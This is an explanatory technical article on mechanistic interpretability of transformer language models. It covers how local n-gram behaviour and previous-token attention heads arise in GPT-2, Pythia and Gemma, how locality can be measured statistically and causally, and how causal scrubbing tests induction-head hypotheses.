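# Local n-gram and previous-token mechanisms in language models

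## What it means for a part of a transformer to be local

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have found parts of these models that seem to use only the last few words or fragments. Some attention heads attend to the previous position. Some neurons fire on a single word, some early layers appear to combine fragments into words, and the output of some components closely resembles a table of which words tend to follow which.

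A part of a transformer is "local" if its behaviour depends only on a short string of nearby text. Such a part is attractive to anyone who wants to explain a model because, in principle, a table over short strings can fully describe what it does. If the part also responds to the language of the document, or to a name forty lines earlier, the table is wrong, though perhaps only occasionally. Almost every part of a transformer has access to all the preceding text, so researchers can rarely tell from the model's design whether a part is local and have to test for it.

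### The parts of a transformer

The model works on tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a fixed tokenizer. A common word is usually one token that includes the preceding space, while other strings are split into several tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but two tokens, "Har" and "vard", without one. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (a bigram has two, a trigram three), and n-gram statistics record how often each token follows a given run in some body of text.

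The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the starting embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a normalising function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

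Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values with those weights, applies an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. With x_j for the stream at position j, and leaving out a scaling factor, the output at position i is

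W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j).

Elhage and colleagues observe that an attention head's computation has two parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. A head can therefore have a very regular attention pattern and still copy something complicated.

The other half of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes an activation a = σ(w_in · x + b_in), where x is the (normalised) residual stream at that position, w_in and b_in are learned weights, and σ is a function that stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and lets positive ones through. The neuron then adds a second learned vector, scaled by a, to the stream. Since a neuron's input comes from only one position, it can respond to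 earlier tokens only if an attention head has carried information about them to that position.

A layer can represent more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. As a result, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues note that if a layer reacts to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must react to more than one. This makes it harder to classify a neuron as local, because the same neuron may respond to a two-token phrase in one document and to some property of the wider text in another. It is unclear how severe this problem is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained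 to split activations into cleaner units. Studying models one neuron at a time may therefore be more practical than it had seemed.

Studies throughout this literature use two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another text, and measure how much worse the model predicts. When Gurnee and colleagues set the output of a neuron that responds to French text to zero, prediction error on French sequences rose by 8% on average in a 70-million-parameter model. The same experiment in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.2%. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy one activation from one run into the other to see what changes. In a related method, Elhage and colleagues rerun a model with its attention patterns frozen at the values from an earlier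 run, so that only what the heads copy can vary.

Locality concerns a component's inputs. Ablation shows what the component's output is good for, so it cannot determine whether the component is local. Patching one of the component's inputs can help, but the most direct method is to change the text and record the component's activation.

### Parts that are local by construction

Call the last k tokens, up to and including the current one, the window. A component is k-local if any two texts that end in the same window give it the same activation. In other words, there is a function f such that

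a(x_1, …, x_t) = f(x_(t−k+1), …, x_t)

for every text, where the x's are now tokens. This is what it means for a component to compute a local function. Position needs a proviso. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons, concentrated in the first three layers, whose activation depends on how far into the text the current token stands, whatever the tokens are. The definition therefore compares windows at the same position, so that a neuron of this sort does not count as reading distant text.

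Very few parts of a transformer satisfy the definition for a small k by design. The token embedding does, and so does a model without layers, the simplest case that Elhage and colleagues consider. Such a model can only map the current token to scores for the next one, so at best it reproduces bigram statistics. Adding a single attention layer removes the guarantee, because any head can put weight on any earlier token. Even a head that puts almost all its weight on the previous token still computes a score for every position it can read, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them. Changing a token five hundred places back therefore shifts the weights, if only slightly.

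A narrow attention pattern also does not prove that a head's output depends only on nearby tokens. Suppose a head in the tenth layer attends only to the previous position. It copies from the residual stream at that position, where nine layers of attention may already have added a summary of the document so far. Its output can therefore depend on tokens earlier than the last two.

The clearest exception among trained models comes from Pythia, a suite of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released for research. In GPT-2, an older family of models from OpenAI, each layer runs attention first, and the MLP then reads a stream that already contains the attention output. Pythia's layers run the two side by side on the same input:

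- in sequence (GPT-2): y = x + Attention(x), then y + MLP(y)
- in parallel (Pythia): x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

In the first layer, x is the embedding of the current token. Pythia also uses rotary position embeddings, which are applied only when the attention heads compare queries with keys, so x carries no information about position. The first MLP therefore depends only on the current token, which makes it exactly 1-local at every model size. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) make this point in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and Gurnee and colleagues left Pythia's first layer out of their search for neurons that respond to n-grams for the same reason. The property is a side effect of the parallel arrangement, which Biderman and colleagues chose because it makes training more efficient.

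The argument does not carry over to models that run attention and MLP in sequence, such as GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In these models the first MLP can receive information from the whole text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, identified hundreds of first-layer neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model that respond to properties of the surrounding text. A statement about "first-layer neurons" therefore means little unless it names the model. Pythia's guarantee covers only its first layer, since the second MLP receives the output of the first-layer heads. From the second layer on, locality is a matter of degree. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team reran a model on truncated texts, they found that the early layers specialised in nearby tokens, but not strictly.

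### A measure of approximate locality

A graded measure is thus more useful than a yes or no. Let a be a component's activation at a token drawn at random from natural text, and let Var(a) be its variance. Define

R²(k) = 1 − E[Var(a | last k tokens)] / Var(a).

The conditional variance is the activation's variance across occurrences of the same window, and E averages it over windows, weighted by how often each occurs. R²(k) is 1 if the window determines the activation and 0 if the average activation is the same after every window.

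This measure applies the standard decomposition of variance from statistics to an activation, and it is not a published benchmark. Var(a) equals E[Var(a | window)] plus Var(E[a | window]) by the law of total variance, so R²(k) is also the share of the variance that the best possible predictor could explain from the last k tokens alone. R²(k) cannot fall as k grows, because a longer window contains the shorter one. Any predictor that a researcher fits will do at most as well as the best possible one on average over natural text, so its score is a lower bound on R²(k).

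*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses a simple version of this formula to classify neurons. It gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether the token contains a digit, and computes how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. The label sorts tokens into two groups, whereas the full formula uses one group for each possible window.

An example shows what we can and cannot learn from this number. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the token "die" in German text, where it is an article, and 0 everywhere else, including on the English verb. (Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar neuron in a Pythia model that fires on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in any other programming language.) If "die" makes up 1% of all tokens and half of its occurrences are German, the neuron is active at 0.5% of positions, and its variance is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975.

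R²(1) is calculated from the current token alone. If that token is not "die", the activation is 0 and no variance remains. If it is "die", the activation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.25. The average remaining variance is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so R²(1) = 1 − 0.0025/0.004975, or about 0.50.

Suppose the previous token identifies the language in 90% of cases, as "für" or "to" would. In the other 10%, it might be a comma or a number, and both languages remain equally likely. Including the previous token then reduces the remaining variance to 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.00025, and R²(2) is about 0.95.

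### Predicting an activation and causing it

A score of 0.95 from two tokens doesn't establish that this neuron is a bigram detector, because the calculation didn't use any information about where the neuron's information about the language comes from. At least two mechanisms fit the score equally well. The heads below the neuron may pass on the previous token, with more distant text making a difference only when that token is uninformative. Or the previous token may play no part, and the neuron may combine "die" with a running estimate of the language that some head has averaged over the preceding few hundred tokens. Both mechanisms would produce identical activations on natural text, because German words mostly occur near other German words, which makes nearby text a good predictor of the activation even if distant text produces it.

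A component of a transformer can be local in two senses. It is statistically local if a short window of tokens predicts its activation well on natural text, meaning that R²(k) is close to 1 for some small k. It is causally local if replacing the distant tokens, while leaving the window in place, changes its activation very little or not at all.

R²(k) and the test of causal locality are closely related. If we draw two texts at random from those that naturally precede a given window, the expected squared difference between the two activations is exactly twice the conditional variance. R²(k) is therefore also a kind of swap experiment, but it uses only distant text that usually comes before that window, while a test of causal locality can use distant text from anywhere.

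The example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose we keep "die" and the token before it, and replace everything earlier with a passage from a randomly chosen document. If the neuron relies on the running estimate of the language, its activation flips at half of all occurrences of "die". This holds whatever share g of the documents is German, because the German occurrences flip with probability 1 − g, the others flip with probability g, and there are equally many of each. Half the mean squared change is then 0.01 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0025, and using this in the formula in place of the conditional variance gives a score of 0.50. The previous token, which seemed to add 45 points to the score, therefore contributes nothing. If the neuron instead relies on the previous token wherever that token is informative, flips occur only in the uninformative tenth of cases, and the score stays at 0.95.

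Leaving position aside, exact causal locality implies perfect statistical locality, because a window that determines the activation on every text also determines it on natural text. The converse is false. If the previous token had always identified the language, R²(2) would have been exactly 1, but the neuron could still have depended only on "die" and text from a hundred tokens back.

Each notion also has a weakness. R²(k) weights everything by frequency, so a dependence on distant text that matters at one token in a hundred thousand hardly changes it. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare in the sample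 to lower the score much. Swaps have the opposite problem because they produce texts that hardly anyone writes, such as an English article that switches to German two words before the end. If the activation changes there, distant tokens do affect the component, but the test doesn't show how often they matter in ordinary text.

The right notion of locality depends on the claim. Statistical locality is enough for predicting activations on ordinary text, but saying that a component *is* a bigram detector is a claim about mechanism and requires causal locality.

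The same ambiguity affects a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues mention that "Obama" often follows "Barack", a regularity that a model can store in its weights as a bigram statistic. A model can also predict "Obama" using an induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In an article that has already named Barack Obama, both mechanisms favour "Obama" after the next "Barack", although the bigram statistic depends on one token and the induction head may depend on a sentence several pages back. Olsson and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Bigram statistics learned in training don't help on such a sequence, so a head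 that still raises the probability of the right token must be using the earlier copy.

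## Heads that attend to the previous token

A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. If that weight were exactly one, the head's output at position t would be W_O W_V x_(t−1), where x_(t−1) is the residual stream at the previous position and W_O and W_V are fixed matrices. In the first layer, that stream contains only the previous token's embedding and perhaps a position signal, so the head adds a record of the previous token to every position.

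Later MLPs need such a record to respond differently to "York" after "New" than to "York" after "in". If the head copied the previous embedding unchanged, the stream would hold the sum of the two embeddings, and "dog bites" would leave the same vector at its second position as "bites dog". In a useful head, the two matrices move the earlier token's embedding into different directions, so that later layers can read the current and previous tokens separately. Once a previous-token head has written a record of the token at t−2 into the stream at t−1, another head in a higher layer can carry that record to t.

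Induction heads also depend on this input. In the circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, and when A occurs again, the induction head attends to the position marked A. This takes two heads in different layers, so one-layer models have no induction heads. Some induction heads use more than one preceding token. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took passages in which AB recurred after an earlier ABC, and changed the text so that only B still matched. In the smallest GPT-2 model, one head's average attention weight on C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while another head in the same layer still averaged 0.43.

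Redirecting a previous-token head can change the model's prediction. When "ninja turtle" appears earlier in the prompt, the smallest GPT-2 assigns "turtle" a probability of 99% after the last "ninja". Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) normally copies "ninja" to the position of "turtle". If an experimenter makes it copy "ninja" to the position of "pirate" instead and doubles its output, the model predicts "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, probably because other previous-token heads still copy "ninja" to the position of "turtle".

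### Finding the previous position in GPT-2

To attend one step back whatever the text, a head must give its highest score to position t−1 for every combination of tokens. GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding before the first layer. Leaving out normalisation, write the stream at that point as x_j = e_j + p_j, where e_j stands for the token and p_j for the position, and write M for W_Qᵀ W_K. The score that position t gives to position j is then

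x_tᵀ M x_j = e_tᵀ M e_j + e_tᵀ M p_j + p_tᵀ M e_j + p_tᵀ M p_j.

Only the last term depends on positions alone. In a previous-token head, this term has to peak at j = t−1 by enough to outweigh the three terms that involve tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) applies a finer version of this split to a model's first layer and finds one head that roughly meets the condition and one that does not. The first head attends strongly to the nearest tokens, as expected from its position term. In the second, the token-comparison term ranges from about −50 to 100 and the position term only from −40 to 0, so the head attends mainly to the current token, which always matches itself.

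GPT-2's position vectors form a helix (*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*), so moving by one position is the same rotation and shift everywhere. In principle, a head could therefore use a single matrix to match every query to the position before it. A previous-token head in a small two-layer model without MLPs seems to use a similar position-based lookup. Sparse autoencoders trained on its queries and keys yield about 250 features each, and nearly every feature corresponds to a single position in the text.

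However, a query that points straight at one position scores its neighbours almost as highly, because their vectors are nearly the same. Suppose the positions lie on a circle, 0.01 radians apart. A query pointing at position t−1 gives it a score of 1 and gives its neighbours cos(0.01), which is only 0.00005 lower. A query along the tangent to the circle at t−1 produces scores that change by 0.01 per step, two hundred times as much, but these scores keep rising beyond t−1.

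The early previous-token heads of GPT-2 small appear to use the tangent anyway and to deal with the drawback in two ways. The causal mask removes every position after t, and a negative response to tokens that match the current one lowers the score at t, which leaves t−1 with the highest score. This fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the head suppresses the previous token too.

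Previous-token heads in GPT-2 make little use of the fine detail in the model's learned position vectors. Averaging these vectors over groups of ten neighbouring positions hardly changes the model's output or the attention patterns of its main previous-token heads. The finer position signal seems to come from the causal mask. Some heads in the first layers attend about evenly to all earlier tokens. Each position has one more token to attend to than the last, so the output of these heads differs slightly from one position to the next. Averaging this signal in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the attention pattern of head 2.2.

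The same treatment just before layer 4 has little effect on head 4.11, whose scores have a distinct peak at t−1. This head seems to combine information that at least six earlier previous-token heads have written to the residual stream. Blocking attention to the previous position at every fifth token in layers 0 to 3 disrupts its pattern, even with the position vectors intact. On average, head 4.11 gives the previous token roughly a hundred times the weight of any other offset. Despite this highly local pattern, it relies on earlier heads to find the previous token, and those heads rely on a position signal that still other heads compute from all the preceding text.

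### Finding it with rotary embeddings

Open models such as Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia use rotary position embeddings. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Position affects the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key only through the difference between their positions. If a pair turns by g radians per token and ρ(g) is the matrix for that rotation, the pair contributes q_tᵀ ρ(g)^(j−t) k_j to the score between a query at position t and a key at position j.

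Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give a construction that turns this into a previous-token head. Let every query be the same vector ψ, and let every key be ψ turned by one extra step, ρ(g)ψ. The score becomes

|ψ|² cos((j − t + 1)g),

which is highest at j = t−1, where the extra turn cancels the gap of one position exactly. Since all queries are equal and all keys are equal, the tokens play no part.

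Such a head needs pairs that rotate quickly. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so a miss of one step lowers its score by 0.46|ψ|², whereas the same miss would barely change the score of a pair that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian. But a fast pair soon returns to nearly the same angle. Forty-four radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so the fastest pair gives the token 45 places back nearly the same score as the previous token. The head can avoid this near-tie by combining pairs that rotate at different speeds. In Google's Gemma 7B, the second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token, and its cosine for the same distant token is −0.99.

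Barbero and colleagues found heads of this sort in Gemma 7B. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fastest pairs; one attends to the previous token and the other to the current one. At the seven positions for which they list the previous-token head's scores, the score for t−1 is higher than the score for t by 10.6 to 30.1. They call the learned mechanism strikingly similar to their construction, which seems a little generous for the previous-token head. If query and key lined up perfectly after rotation, the score would equal the product of their lengths, but this head reaches only 18% to 45% of that limit, compared with roughly 70% to 80% for the current-token head. Barbero and colleagues expected some gap, because the previous-token head also has to learn the extra rotation.

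Rotary embeddings make a previous-token head easy to build, but the model still has to learn it in training. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. Scores therefore don't have to decay with distance, although researchers often justify rotary embeddings on the grounds that they do. When queries and keys are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

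Without any position signal, a single head cannot consistently focus on the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text made of a start token followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half of the weight. The proof covers a head in isolation. Several heads together can recover position from the causal mask, as GPT-2's early layers illustrate. But a rotary model can have a sharp previous-token head in its first layer, which may affect how early it can start to join word pieces into words.

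### Why a head can be local only in short texts

The construction for rotary models comes with a condition. Barbero and colleagues first fix a maximum text length and then choose ψ long enough to bring the weight on t−1 as close to one as required. The order matters because of the softmax. If position t−1 outscores each of n equal competitors by a margin m, its weight is

exp(m) / (exp(m) + n) = 1 / (1 + n·exp(−m)).

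The weight depends on the number of competitors as well as on the margin:

| Margin m | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 15 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |

A head with a margin of 5 attends almost entirely to the previous token in a short sentence, but after a thousand tokens it puts 87% of its weight on other tokens. To keep a weight of w on the previous token against n equal competitors, the margin must be ln n + ln(w/(1−w)), so it must grow by 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer. The smallest of the seven margins in Gemma's previous-token head, 10.6, would give the previous token a weight of 0.98 against 1,000 equal competitors and 0.83 against 8,000, which is about the length of Gemma's context. These margins compare the previous token only with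 the current one, so a stronger competitor elsewhere would lower these weights.

In practice, the other tokens have unequal scores, and a single high-scoring one can draw much of the attention away from t−1. Suppose the previous token scores 10 higher than every other token in a context of 1,000 positions. If one distant token's score rises to match it, the weight on t−1 falls from 0.96 to 0.49, which roughly halves what the head copies from t−1.

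### Scores that identify previous-token heads

Researchers usually identify these heads by averaging the weight A_(t,t−1) over many positions and texts. Any threshold for calling something a previous-token head is partly a convention, because heads differ by degree. In 69 of the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, the previous position receives more average weight on natural text than any other offset, but few of these heads attend to it nearly as sharply as head 4.11. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also reports that previous-token scores fall off gradually, with no clear break in the ranking, whereas the top three duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, score far above the rest.

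Natural text also makes it hard to separate position from content, because adjacent tokens often belong to the same word or phrase. A head that attends to related tokens can therefore earn a high score without following a positional rule. Random tokens remove most of these relations. The *Projection Kernel* study uses 100 randomly drawn tokens, repeated once to make a sequence of 200, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also averages attention over random sequences. A head that still attends to t−1 on such input is responding mainly to position.

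Random tokens have the opposite weakness. Suppose a head attends to the previous token only when that token is the first half of a split word. Random sequences almost never put the two halves next to each other, so the head scores close to zero even if it does this reliably in natural text. Computing both scores is useful because a head that scores high on natural text and low on random tokens probably depends on content.

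Neither average distinguishes a head that always gives t−1 half of its weight from one that gives it all of its weight half of the time. Both averages also depend on text length. By the softmax formula, a head with a margin of 6 over all competitors has a weight of 0.67 on the previous token at position 200 and 0.17 at position 2,000, so a test on 200 tokens overstates how strongly the head attends to the previous token in longer texts. The scores measure only where a head reads, not whether the rest of the model uses just the previous token's information from that head. Researchers can test the latter with causal scrubbing, which swaps parts of a head's input for those from other texts.

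### Attention to the first token and the current token

The previous token receives a modest share of the attention in a large model. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B in passages of 2,048 tokens. It excludes attention to sinks, which are positions, typically the first token, that absorb a head's surplus attention. Of the remainder, 8.1% goes to the previous token, 7.2% to the current token and 18.1% to the tokens two to eight places back. The previous token therefore gets about three times as much as each of those seven tokens does on average. Content tokens at least 65 places back receive 18.4%, more than the previous and current tokens combined.

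According to the same work, every head needs a sink, a token to attend to when no other is relevant, because its attention weights must add up to one. Barbero and colleagues describe an example in Gemma 7B. The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. An apostrophe at t−1 gets a score of about 7, the start token about 2, and the other positions between roughly 0 and −12. The start token therefore has the highest score unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case the margin of about 5 gives the apostrophe over 99% of the weight that the two tokens share.

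In this head, a low-frequency rotary pair favours the start token over all others at any distance, while the high-frequency pairs appear to make the head respond to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token. On a text with few apostrophes, the average previous-token score would be close to zero, and the head would seem to attend only to the start of the text.

Other heads attend mostly to the current token. In the *Projection Kernel* study they appear mainly in early layers, and Barbero and colleagues found them in both the first and the last layer of Gemma 7B. It is unclear why a model would learn such heads, because the residual stream already carries the current token's information forward. Barbero and colleagues suggest they may be a training "bug" but leave the question open.

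These heads can also differ in how local they are. Gemma's versions rely on position, so an earlier copy of the current token should have little effect on them. The first-layer head in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* gives high scores to identical tokens. It strongly favors the current position on average, but some of its attention could go to an earlier copy of the same token, even one hundreds of positions back.

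### Dependence on content, and heads with several jobs

A head whose attention depends on content can still be local. Checking whether the previous token is an apostrophe requires only the last two tokens, and the start token is the same in every text. In later layers, however, the head may not be local, because the key at t−1 may contain information that another head moved there from distant tokens.

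*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads across many texts, gives an example of this from a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, although the head is not a previous-token head. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated token "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The two tokens alone would not have explained the pattern, because the relevant part of the key came from elsewhere.

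Luger and colleagues also studied an early head in the same model that earlier work had identified as tracking line width. It attends from one newline to a previous newline, which helps the model compute the length of the current line. In other texts, the same head connects the pieces of split words, such as "ability" back to "interpret", and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". The pieces of a word or year are usually adjacent, but the previous newline can be a whole line away. An analysis limited to a two-token window would therefore capture much of this head's behaviour but miss its role in tracking line width.

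The head responds to a narrower range of years than it first appeared to. Examples from ordinary text, and an analysis of which query and key features produced the score, both suggested a rule that covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones. Finding this boundary required changing the input systematically, because average scores or a handful of typical examples could not have shown it.

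The evidence that the three behaviours are separate is good but incomplete. The head's queries, keys and outputs form distinct clusters for years, word pieces and newlines. Luger and colleagues treat this clustering as a way to generate hypotheses. They point out that a stronger test, which they had not done, would split the head into three smaller heads and check that together they reproduce the original.

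Most attention heads may perform more than one task. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 using sparse autoencoders trained on the combined output of each attention layer. For each head, they used the autoencoder's weights to find the ten features it contributes to most, then checked by hand whether those features were related. Only 14 heads passed, so they estimate that about 90% perform at least two different tasks. One of the 14 is head 4.11, whose top ten features all fit a previous-token head.

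Kissane and colleagues checked one of the other heads, 10.2, without relying on the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks, which supports the claim for this head. The 90% figure is less certain because it rests on ten features per head and on a human judgement about which features are related. A broader definition of a single job would lower it. The method also analyses what heads write but does not explain how they choose where to attend. A head that always attends to the previous token could still count as having several jobs if it passed on several unrelated kinds of information from that token.

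A head has more room for separate jobs than a neuron does. Luger and colleagues note that a neuron has only one output vector, so when a neuron has several meanings, other neurons have to help determine which one applies. A head's output can vary in many dimensions. It can write word pieces in one set of directions and line widths in another, and later layers can tell them apart without using the output of any other head. Finding that a head does several jobs therefore doesn't prove superposition.

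Several heads can also share one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights into components that can extend across heads. Head 1.1 has the clearest previous-token pattern in the model, but many other heads, including some in the same layer, also give substantial weight to t−1. The paper traces this to the interaction between one query component and one key component that the heads of that layer share. Removing that interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. Ablating head 1.1 alone would therefore leave part of this model's previous-token mechanism in place.

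## Testing a previous-token head by swapping its inputs

Researchers can test whether later heads need anything beyond the previous token by letting a previous-token head pass on real information from position t−1 and filling in everything else from an unrelated text. If only the previous token matters, the model should predict as well as before. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a general method for such tests, and Redwood tried it on the induction heads of a small model.

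The method starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for some behaviour and what information each part carries. If the hypothesis implies that an input is irrelevant, the researchers replace that input with its value on another text. They make all these replacements in the same run and measure the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

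Redwood Research prefers swapping in values from another text to setting activations to zero or to their average. Later layers may never receive an activation of zero in ordinary use, so the loss can rise for that reason alone. A value from another text has the usual size and variation and lacks only the connection to the right answer.

### The model and the baseline

The model has two layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It adds position vectors to the inputs of queries and keys but not values, so a head in layer 0 copies only token embeddings. The researchers used plots of attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

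The researchers used web texts of 300 tokens and scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens. To choose these tokens, they compared a bigram table with a simple induction rule, which raises the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. They kept the tokens after which the induction rule predicted better on average, so the sample also includes individual cases where induction fails.

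The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. When the output of the two induction heads came from another text, the loss was 0.213. The scores in this experiment are shares of that gap of 0.053:

recovered = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160),

where L is the loss after the replacements. A score of 100% means that the model does as well as the intact one on average, and 0% means that it does no better than with the induction heads' output scrambled.

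### The single-token hypothesis

The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After a second "urs", an induction head should attend to the earlier "ley" and predict it again. On the standard account, the head's query comes only from the embedding of the current "urs", its value only from the embedding of the earlier "ley", and its key at "ley" only from head 0.0, which has copied the first "urs" there.

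For the key, the researchers tested a strict claim: head 0.0 passes on only the previous token, and its attention pattern is unrelated to the current text. If a prime marks everything taken from the other text, the head's output at position t becomes

A′_(t,t−1) W_O W_V x_(t−1) + Σ_(j≠t−1) A′_(t,j) W_O W_V x′_j.

When the model computes this key, only x_(t−1) comes from the original text. Everything else, including the outputs of the other layer-0 heads and the embedding at position t, comes from the other text.

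This restored 79% of the lost performance. The claim about values restored 90% and the claim about queries 51%, but all three together restored only 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times:

| What the induction heads receive from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values; previous token through head 0.0 for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
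| The same tokens, also through the other layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, with selected layer-0 heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with same-token heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As above, with two kinds of attention pattern for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

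In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores, so we can use the separate scores to estimate roughly where the errors are. In the first row, a perfect account of the keys would raise the product only from 36% to 46%, while a perfect account of the queries would raise it to 71%. The low joint score of 35% therefore comes mainly from the claim about queries, and the strict claim about the previous-token head does much better than that score suggests.

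### The route and the reach of the information

Several layer-0 heads put much of their attention on the current token, so they add a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to read both this copy and the original embedding. In the first revision, the researchers therefore let every layer-0 head contribute the current token to queries and values, and the previous token to keys. The attention weights still came from the other text, so the heads could contribute only through the attention they typically pay to these positions. The joint score rose from 35% to 62%, although the real information came from the same window of tokens as before.

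Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens, including the current one, raised the score to 76%. This was the smallest set of positions tested that captured nearly all of the effect. A longer match provides stronger evidence for copying by an induction head. For example, when "urs" recurs in "Dursley", the "D" before it matches too.

Much of the remaining error came from heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to copies of the current token wherever they occur. In one passage, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to all the earlier copies of that token. An attention pattern from another text misrepresents such a head because the copies are in different places. When the researchers left these heads and head 0.0 intact, the score reached 91%. However, that score is weak evidence about locality because the intact heads could read the whole text.

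The next version restored the limit. It replaced the output of the three same-token heads with what they would have written if they had attended only to the current token, and took the difference between this and their actual output from the other text. It applied the change to the queries, kept the three-token version of the keys, and scored 86%. In layer 0, an earlier copy of " Democratic" has the same value vector as the current one, so attending to either has the same effect. The output of these heads is therefore close to a function of the current token, even though they attend across the whole text.

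Redwood Research gives both 86% and 89% as the score of its final hypothesis. The 89% figure includes one more change, for cases where head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token as usual. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe is two tokens, and the head skips them to attend from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself.

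The researchers wrote a short rule that classifies each position as typical or atypical from the current and previous tokens. They then took head 0.0's attention pattern from a position of the same class in another text. This raised the score for keys from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%. The rule is crude because it treats all atypical positions alike, although the head behaves differently across them. But the rule also depends only on nearby tokens, so the 89% joint score requires no information from the original text outside the three-token windows.

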